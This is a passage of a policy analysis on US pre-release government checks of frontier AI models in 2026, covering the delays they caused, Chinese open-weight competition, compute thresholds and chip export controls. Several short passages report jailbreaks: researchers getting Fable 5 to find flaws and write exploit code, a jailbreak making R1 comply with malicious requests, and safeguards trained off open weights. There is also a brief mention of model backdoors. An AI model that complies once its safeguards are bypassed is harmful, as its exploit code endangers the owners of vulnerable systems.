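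Sacks called that cut "a game changer" because American laboratories could now comply "without delaying new model releases", NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported. The following Monday he warned against going further and creating an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said "every month counts" because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

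The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because under the order the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it to themselves. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, pointed out that the order envisages this narrower release first. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, instead described the 30 days as the time before public release.

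### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In the last week of June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the initial release to a small group of partners. A source told Axios that the offices asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

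On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected restrictions this severe. CAISI continued testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch and roughly when its chief executive, Altman, had told staff to expect it.

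The 13 days were of some use. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive". He had a reason to praise them, since they could also delay his next model. On the day of the limited launch, OpenAI had said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

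The thirteen-day estimate of the delay the government caused could be too high or too low. It is too high if OpenAI would have staggered the launch a little anyway, and too low if the month of previews pushed back the limited launch. OpenAI also spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and some of that work probably overlapped with the previews.

### Anthropic's Fable 5

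Anthropic lost a similar amount of time with Fable 5, but for a different reason. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, meant for general use. Anthropic spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations before releasing the model on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

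Officials acted after they learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the finding minor and reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

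The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The Fable 5 affair is poor evidence for premise 5 because those 19 days resulted from a recall, not a check before release. The government had taken part in testing the product, then recalled it under export-control powers that predate the June order and are unrelated to the AI rules Sacks and Thierer opposed. Repealing every safety rule for AI developers would leave those powers in place. Anthropic used the affair to argue for a law setting out how the government could block unsafe releases, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. Such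 a process might have prevented the recall, or it might have kept Fable 5 off the market from the start.

### The framework after August

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies went to Washington the next day to review it, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

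It is hard to tell how long checks have taken since then, because the government classifies the threshold for covered models and companies choose whether to take part. A release date alone doesn't show whether officials examined a model. GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was finished, so later reviews could be quicker than its review if procedures are settled, or slower if more agencies take part.

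The administration's next step added no new check before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The commitments centre on independent audits and the companies' internal controls. Duball described the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

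### The delays as a share of the lead

The table compares these waits with Sacks's figure of six to nine months and with a lead of four months, which is close to the lowest estimate for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index.

| Wait | Share of a nine-month lead | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 30 days (the June order) | 11% | 16% | 25% |
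| 90 days (the May draft) | 33% | 49% | 74% |

By Sacks's own estimate of the lead, a wait like GPT-5.6's is a minor setback, while a 90-day wait would be a serious one. His campaign against the May draft was reasonable on these numbers. Any wait matters more if the lead is shorter. By the most alarming estimate, Kimi K3 was a little over a month behind, so even a 30-day wait would use up most of the lead.

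The table assumes that the developer would have released its model on the day the check began. Usually it would not have, because a new model needs testing, safeguards and computers to run on. Let $O$ be the number of days that a developer would spend on such preparations anyway, $G$ the length of the government's review, and $P$ the period in which only trusted partners have the model. If the review starts as soon as the model is finished and runs alongside the preparations, the added delay is

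$$\max(0,\; G + P - O)$$

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, which gives an $O$ of 42 days. If $P$ is the 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent with its first customers, a 30-day review adds one day of delay (30 + 13 − 42) and a 90-day review adds 61. On these assumptions, Sacks was nearly right that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying releases, and right that the cut from 90 days was important.

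GPT-5.6 fits the formula too. Officials had the model for about six weeks, but the public saw only the last 13 days as a delay. If a developer hands over its model only when it is otherwise ready to launch, however, the whole review counts as delay.

A developer's own caution can also delay a release longer than a government check does. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and, though no law required it to wait, did not offer the public a model of that class until Fable 5 two months later, in June.

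### Whether the delays add up

A fixed wait shrinks the lead only once if the developer keeps working on its next model at full speed. The trouble starts when a review also holds up that next model. Suppose that each review adds $d$ days to a release and that a fraction $f$ of those days is also lost to the development of the next model. By the $n$th release, the developer is behind its original timetable by

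$$D_n = d\,[\,1 + (n-1)f\,]$$

The table gives the total after four releases, which could be about a year's work.

| Added by each review | No work lost ($f = 0$) | A fifth lost ($f = 0.2$) | All lost ($f = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 13 days | 21 days | 52 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 48 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 144 days | 360 days |

If development stopped completely during each 30-day review, the delays would use up a six-month lead by the seventh release. That assumption is extreme, but if $f$ is above zero, the total delay still grows with each review. Much of premise 5 therefore depends on the size of $f$.

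Reviews could also delay the next model by taking up staff and chips. OpenAI kept experts in Washington for reviews, and after the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to put its own technical staff alongside government testers and to give the government a "significant compute allocation" for tests and research. The people and chips used this way are probably a small part of what such companies have.

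Lost revenue could also matter, since the money from one model helps pay for the next. If a model is a company's best product for four months, a 13-day wait takes away about a tenth of that time. But if the successor has to wait as well, the older model remains the best product for 13 more days, so most of the loss happens only once. These figures understate the harm to a company that is short of cash or whose customers leave for a competitor during the wait.

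Developers also learn from their users. A limited release hinders this less than a complete ban, because the first customers can report problems. Some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 long before its limited release. The head of one software company wrote on the day of the model's public release that he had been testing it "for months".

In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that American laboratories constantly leapfrog each other and that this pressure has helped to drive AI's rapid progress. If a model is waiting for a government tester, its competitors may feel less need to hurry. This could slow everyone down without appearing in the record of any single review. Waiting could also speed up progress, because a developer whose model is stuck in review has time to improve the next one before its competitors respond.

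The June order helps keep $f$ low because it covers only release. While officials test a finished model, its developer can still use it inside the company, including for research on its successor. Of the government's actions that summer, the Fable 5 directive came closest to slowing development itself. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as foreign customers, from using the two models, so it could have interfered with the company's research.

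Delaying an American model's release may also delay foreign developers. If a Chinese company trains on the model's outputs, it can't start until it has access to the model, so a 13-day delay in public release also delays its start by 13 days. In that case, the lead in released models shrinks by less than the table of shares indicates.

### A licence in all but name

Critics of the June order worried less about the 30 days than about what a voluntary review would become. According to Lennett, Thierer wrote that the order stopped short of a formal licence but called its supposed voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also called the order voluntary in form but noted how much official machinery it set up, including a government-managed review window.

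The GPT-5.6 release gave these critics their best evidence. Less than four weeks after Trump signed an order ruling out preclearance, OpenAI was launching the model to customers the government had approved. In Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. The official was right about the law, but two weeks before the request to OpenAI, Commerce had pushed a competitor's best product off the market within hours, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by refusing. Levi and colleagues listed milder pressures on companies that stay out of the framework, which may find it harder to win government contracts or to get early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

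Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market research organisation in Florida, had predicted something like this a month before the order. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) pointed to China, where officials turned a registry into a licence by withholding acceptance. He argued that officials who control a model's release can demand almost anything, because the company earns nothing from the model until it is released. They might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with government policy.

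This objection remains serious despite the formal denial in the June order. But it concerns the power that a review gives officials, and it would apply even if every review took a day. Loesel was not much troubled by the delay. He preferred that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI "a few weeks" before release, which is about as long as the GPT-5.6 check took.

### Uncertainty and the reaction of investors

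Companies and investors complained most about not knowing what to expect. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described an "ad hoc regulatory environment" in which the government's role before release was still unsettled. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios he supported clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

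An unpredictable wait can do more harm than its average length suggests. If nine models in ten pass the check without delay and the tenth is held for 90 days, the average wait is nine days, shorter than GPT-5.6's. But a company that has promised a model to customers, or rented computers to run it on, has to allow for 90 days every time or accept a one-in-ten chance of breaking its promises. A fixed wait of 30 days might suit it better.

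The secret framework makes the delay worse for companies that have not seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left developers of open models out of the preview, and that groups from the left and the right wanted the document published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so they can prepare for a review while a model is still in training. A small competitor may not know whether its model is covered. Thierer and Khan, who agree on little else about AI policy, could both object to this unequal access.

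The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors, because AI companies are worth less if the government can hold back their most valuable products. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it had filed papers for a stock market listing. Bove thought the listing was threatened by the risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at will. If investors demand a higher return because of this risk, developers will find it harder to pay for chips and research, and $f$ will rise. One investor's text message is not enough to establish how large the effect is, and Kedrosky was responding to a recall and a restricted launch that came within two weeks of each other, when nobody knew what would happen next.

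### Sacks and Kimi K3

Sacks turned against the restrictions in late June. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to adopt a strategy of favouring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Three weeks later, as in January 2025, he had a Chinese model to cite. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he called its scores "concerning" and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

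The dates do not support Sacks, although he had a better case than in 2025 because the government had by now held back American models. Fable 5 was back on 1 July and GPT-5.6 was public on 9 July, a week before K3 appeared, so K3 still faced American competition. K3 was also far too large a project for Moonshot to have started during the few weeks of restrictions. Without the restrictions, Moonshot could have released the same K3 on the same day, and people would have compared it with the same two American models.

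An earlier slowdown is harder to rule out. If scaling01 was right to suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models, uncertainty about the rules had delayed releases by more than 13 days. Nobody outside the two companies could check this, but it is a more plausible explanation of how American policy could have affected K3's ranking than anything in Sacks's post.

Sacks's two positions that summer conflict less than they seem to. In June he accepted a voluntary 30-day window because he thought it would delay nothing. In July he attacked approval in advance, and he had two reasons to think it was coming. The voluntary process had just delayed GPT-5.6, and five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that failed independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Sacks attributed such proposals to "hysteria,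 fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". But if 30 days of testing can run alongside a developer's own preparations, it can do so whether it is voluntary or compulsory. A compulsory system adds the chance of a refusal, and the delay this causes depends on how often officials refuse and how quickly a developer can fix the problem.

### Measuring the delay properly

A proper measurement would compare a model's release date with the date it would have come out without a check. Nobody can observe the second date, so the best substitute is the launch date in the company's internal plans. It should be written down before officials ask for anything, because a company that missed its own deadline would be tempted to blame the government afterwards. Researchers would also need to know when training ended, when officials got access, when they finished, and what they asked the developer to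 change. The government could publish these dates six months after each release without revealing much of commercial value.

They would also need to compare covered models with others. Suppose that after the framework took effect, the average time from the end of training to release rose from 42 to 62 days for covered models and from 30 to 36 days for all others. The six extra days for the others presumably have a different cause, so the check would account for about 14 of the 20 extra days for covered models. This estimate could still be too high, because covered models are the ones most useful to hackers, and developers might have begun testing those for longer anyway. With only a handful of covered models a year, one difficult case could also change the average a lot.

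The effect on later models would take longest to detect. The top American score on Epoch AI's index rises about 14 points a year. If reviews slowed development by a tenth, it would rise 12.6 points, leaving it 1.4 points lower after a year. Individual scores are uncertain by about two points, so even a slowdown that would eventually end the US lead could go unnoticed in the index for more than a year.

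## Whether American checks matter when Chinese models can be downloaded

In April 2025, Fist told the committee that testing American models before release is "likely insufficient" to stop dangerous skills in hacking or biological weapons from spreading, because developers around the world quickly publish models with new abilities. His argument would hold even if the tests took no time. If officials found such a skill in an American model and kept the model from the public, a foreign developer would soon give away another model with the same skill.

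R1 became a famous example of a problem described eight months before its release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) said that controlling which AI systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Unlike the race argument, which concerns a rule's drawbacks, this argument concerns how much protection the rule gives. It justifies dropping the checks only if the downloadable model already has the dangerous ability, or will have it so soon that a delay would help no one. Foreign developers must also be able to make progress without help from American releases, and the checks must serve no other purpose.

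### Whether the foreign model has the ability yet

R1 was a poor example of a dangerous model that anyone could download. It roughly matched o1, which had mostly performed about as well as older models in government tests of hacking and biology. So o1 had little dangerous capability for a check to hold back or for R1 to spread. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a model which is "not that powerful" is no concern, whether or not its developer publishes it.

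Fist's premise was doubtful when he testified, but it became true for hacking about a year and a half later. Fist noted that American models had gone from solving 5 percent of a set of hacking exercises in 2023 to over 30 percent in 2024. In July 2026, the best American models were still far ahead of Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws in Chrome. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China.

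Attackers do not always need the best model. The committee also describes break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No check on the next American model could have affected these break-ins, because the attacker already had everything needed to carry them out.

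### R1's safeguards

A model that can help with something harmful may still refuse, but R1 refused very little. In CAISI's tests, a common jailbreak got its May 2025 update to comply with nearly all malicious requests, and the ChinaTalk interview discussed DeepSeek's willingness to generate information about bioweapons.

These findings can support opposite policies. Supporters of mandatory testing can cite them as evidence of what a developer neglects when nobody requires it to test for such dangers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls for testing every model, including Chinese ones, for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. People who think testing is futile can argue from the same findings that American safeguards inconvenience honest users while everyone else switches to a model that has none.

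The evidence does not fully support either use. A model that readily answers a question about weapons is dangerous only if the answer is right and hard to find elsewhere, and tests of refusals do not measure this. Stronger safeguards in R1 would also have achieved less than CAISI's result suggests, since anyone who has a model's parameters can train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so for Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

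Whether a model's weights are public matters a great deal for misuse. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within a day, but DeepSeek cannot disable a copy of R1 on someone else's computer. Amodei called the question of public weights "mostly" a "red herring", but he was talking mainly about commercial competition, where he may well be right.

### What a delay gives defenders

Three days before Fist testified, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar case in more detail in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Its central idea is the "adaptation buffer", the period between a leading developer finding a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, public authorities know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

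Let $R$ be the number of days from the discovery until the American developer releases the model, and $F$ the number of days until a foreign developer publishes one that can do the same. Defenders then have a head start of

$$B = \min(R, F)$$

Each day that a check adds to $R$ gives defenders another day, but only until $R$ reaches $F$. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 and the report on Zhipu's model came in September, so $F$ was roughly 200 days. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone after six weeks, a further 30-day check would have lengthened defenders' head start from 42 days to 72. A year-long check would have given them no extra time from the seventh month on.

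This estimate depends on one developer's judgement that the two models were comparable. It is near the short end of the range Amodei gave in May 2026, when he said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

Fist wanted to use the head start for what he called "pre-deployment hardening". An American company that found a new hacking ability in its model would tell the government and the operators of power grids and other essential systems. It would then use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, including the free software libraries that much of the economy depends on. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos a year later. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at the leading laboratories also said they wanted to work with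 the government to get defensive tools to defenders faster.

How useful a 200-day buffer is depends on the danger. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Developing medicines takes longer. Fist cited Operation Warp Speed, which produced a Covid vaccine in under a year, as a model of urgency, but even that pace could be too slow for a 200-day buffer. Toner's suggestions for biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, would have to begin before any model had the dangerous ability. Toner therefore also wanted better forecasts, which lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and warned that if AI advanced very fast, the buffer might be too short regardless.

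### How much American releases help foreign developers

So far $F$ has been a fixed date that nothing in America affects. But if a Chinese developer trains its model on an American model's outputs, the Chinese model appears some time $c$ after the American release, so $F = R + c$. The head start is then $R$, and each day of checking adds a day to it, without limit.

Several American officials believe that Chinese developers take abilities from American models. A House panel claimed in April 2025 that DeepSeek had probably used "unlawful" distillation, citing testimony from OpenAI (Claims Journal, *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*, 2025). In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable by "covert" though not necessarily illegal methods (Chan and O'Brien, *Meet the American techies*, 2026). Beijing calls such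 accusations "groundless". The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Anyone who accepts that conclusion must also accept that American releases affect which abilities spread.

The dates in the Moonshot case limit how much Fable could have contributed. The public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and 15 in July. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough for a final stage, since DeepSeek's last training of R1 took about 80 hours. Moonshot may also have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. Most likely, American outputs improved K3 somewhat, and Moonshot would have had a strong model without them. Better evidence will be hard to get. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown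 on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings, who compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

### What the checks are still good for

When Fist called testing "insufficient" in his testimony, he meant that defensive work needs to be added to it, not that the government should stop doing it. His proposal still requires someone to examine models before release, because a company can't harden the power grid against an ability it has not yet found.

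The more sweeping critics object to trying to lock an AI ability away for good. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was workable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Toner adds that whatever takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good home computer a couple of years later, so a permanent ban on an ability would require ever more intrusive surveillance. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* prefers hardening systems against misuse to denying adversaries access. These objections are strong, but they have much less force against holding a model for 30 days while companies repair their software,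 which Toner supports in principle and calls "precautionary friction".

Some dangers also don't depend on what foreign developers release. For example, an American model might act in ways its developer cannot control. Toner explicitly leaves this risk out of the argument.

Even for misuse, the futility argument works only if nearly everyone an American company turns away goes to the trouble of using a foreign model. If half would, the check still stops the other half. According to Fist's figures, people used ChatGPT 5 billion times in March 2025 and DeepSeek's chatbot 800 million times, which suggests that convenience mattered then. Switching has become easier since. By July 2026 the five most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese, though most of its customers are software developers, so the ranking is weak evidence of what criminals use.

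### Models too small for the rules

Rules that apply only above a certain size can also miss cheap models. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the 10^26 at which the Biden order required reports. SB 1047 would have covered only models that passed the same threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for computing. DeepSeek, using a similar pricing method, put the cost of V3's final run at $5.576 million, about an eighteenth of that. Turning V3 into R1 added only 5 percent to the cost. An American company that built R1 by the same methods would not have had to report it under the order or follow SB 1047's safety rules.

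The threshold did not put American companies at a disadvantage, because the American models that V3 matched were exempt too. Fist cites an estimate of 3.65 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 times as many as V3 but well below the threshold of 10^26. The Commerce Department had said that hardly any model in use exceeded the threshold.

Defenders of such thresholds can reply that they were meant to catch only the leaders. Toner's distinction between two purposes is useful here. If a government wants to know how fast the most advanced AI is progressing, it can watch the largest training runs, and it loses little by missing a cheaper copy that comes out months later. If it wants to control a particular ability wherever it appears, a fixed number fails quickly. Suppose that an ability first requires $C$ operations, that the threshold is $T$, and that better methods cut the requirement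 by a factor of $g$ every year. Developers can produce the ability without crossing the threshold after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln g}$$

years. For a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations, with $T$ at 10^26 and the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, $t$ is 0.61 years, or a little over seven months.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 weakens this defence more than R1 did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who knows the real figures as Anthropic's chief science officer, said outsiders had usually guessed too high. If the Biden order had still been in force with its original threshold, it would have missed several of the leading models it was designed to cover. *backslashN's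 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most". If they are, the order would still have covered the models that worried the government most.

A regulator could lower the number, as the Biden order did for biological models, at the price of covering many more companies.

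A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Trump's order of June 2026 works this way, so it would cover a small, efficient model that hacks as well as Mythos. But nobody knows whether such a rule covers a model until the model exists, whereas a company can calculate the size of a training run in advance and plan for the rules that will apply.

Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have discussed a measure between the two, called pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Because this loss falls as a model improves, whether through more computing or better methods, a limit based on it would account for DeepSeek's efficiency. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in it, and R1 illustrates one. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics examination about fivefold without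 changing its pretraining loss.

Lawmakers can also set thresholds by company size. California's SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't change when someone finds a cheaper training method. But a revenue threshold would exempt a young company with a wealthy owner and few sales, which fairly describes DeepSeek in January 2025.

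### Proposals to keep Chinese models out

Someone who thinks Chinese models make American checks futile can argue for dropping the checks or for restricting the models. The Trump administration considered several ways to restrict them in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a license. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation killed all of these plans.

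The proposals kept coming back. A panel of several agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Kimi K3 revived the idea a month later. Sacks opposed it, as he had opposed rules on American models, and accused the leading American laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Jensen Huang said that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which itself argued for testing and restricting the Chinese ones. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in favour of open models. Nvidia had an obvious interest, because people who run their own models need chips.

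The White House settled on defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Officials had discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but after protests from Silicon Valley they turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The August 2026 review framework states that it does not restrict open models after release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted anyone over distillation, and Anthropic had introduced its own technical defences against copying (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking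 Action*, 2026).

The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which a House committee warned about in 2012 and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. A model is harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and punishing those who copy American models.

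Such restrictions address a different worry from the one in the futility argument. Fist warned that a developer could give a model a hidden backdoor that nobody knows how to detect, and keeping Chinese models out of American banks and power companies would reduce that risk. It would do little about misuse, because hackers, especially those abroad, would ignore a ban even if law-abiding companies obeyed it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* doubted that the government could enforce a ban on something people can download and keep. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the related point that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

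*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes requiring all models, wherever they come from, to pass the same safety tests before they can enter the American market. Otherwise, American companies might have to pay for testing while Chinese companies sell to the same customers without it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation company Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June while Fable 5 was offline. The tests would also give Chinese developers that want American business customers a reason to take safety seriously. But anyone could still download a model that failed, so the proposal protects customers much better than it protects the victims of an attack.

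The supply of free Chinese models may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, hackers could no longer easily download the strongest Chinese models, and a check on American ones would delay them for longer than it does now.

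## R1 as an argument for and against chip export controls

Export controls on chips are meant to slow Chinese developers before they have a model to release openly. Some commentators took R1's release as proof that the controls had failed, while others took it as a reason to tighten them. Both sides were arguing about a few Nvidia chips and when Nvidia could legally sell them in China.

### The chips DeepSeek had

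The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. Its rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Officials knew this would stop sales to China of Nvidia's A100, then the best AI chip on the market, and its planned successor, the H100. Gregory Allen reports in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that they expected Chinese companies to make do with a chip from 2017. They also thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits.

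Nvidia found a quicker way, using tiny electrical fuses in its chips that it can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. It used them to slow the A100's connections without reducing its processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with some re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not announce a fix until October 2023. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the new rule took effect on 17 November. In the year before the rule, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although some of those chips had little to do with AI.

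| Chip | What it could do | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | The best AI chip on the market in mid-2022 | Legal until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | An A100 with slower connections | Legal until autumn 2023 |
| H100 | The A100's faster successor | Never legal |
| H800 | Calculates as fast as an H100, with slower connections | Legal until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | Weak for training, good for running finished models | Legal when R1 came out |

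DeepSeek reported training V3 and R1 on H800s. Its parent, High-Flyer, had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when it was still legal to sell them to China. SemiAnalysis's count of 50,000 chips includes about 10,000 H100s, which someone would have had to smuggle into China, and some Chinese news reports say that DeepSeek used H100s for R1. Amodei noted that Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant".

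Nvidia and DeepSeek both had reason to deny any smuggling, so V3's design is better evidence than their statements. The industry analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that much of DeepSeek's engineering works around slow connections between chips. That work would have been far less useful on H100s, so DeepSeek very probably trained V3 on H800s. It could still have used other chips for experiments.

### Whether R1 showed that the controls had failed

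The simplest argument against the controls is that DeepSeek built R1 despite them. This is a fair criticism of the October 2022 rule, which left the H800 on sale for a year. It is a much weaker criticism of the October 2023 rule, which could not remove chips already in China, and those bought in 2023 were still usable in 2024. Allen calls R1 a lagging effect of the flawed first rule.

The history of smuggling suggests that chips became scarce only after the October 2023 rule. The Information, a technology news site, reported that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s. By early 2024, according to industry sources quoted by CSIS, smugglers were moving H100s in large numbers, and The Information interviewed members of eight networks that had each done more than $100 million of business. This demand suggests that Chinese companies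 needed the chips, but the smuggling also shows that the rule didn't keep all of them out of China.

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued that by cutting off advanced chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation, since DeepSeek had to become efficient. If she is right, the controls helped the country they were meant to slow. Thierer, at the R Street Institute, thought controls could delay Chinese developers but not stop them.

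Allen accepts that the H800's limits led DeepSeek to use certain methods, but he has three objections to Zhang's argument. The first is that every AI company was already trying to get more from each chip, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. V3's cost supports him, because it was roughly what the general trend predicts. If scarcity had strongly driven efficiency, V3 should have been much cheaper.

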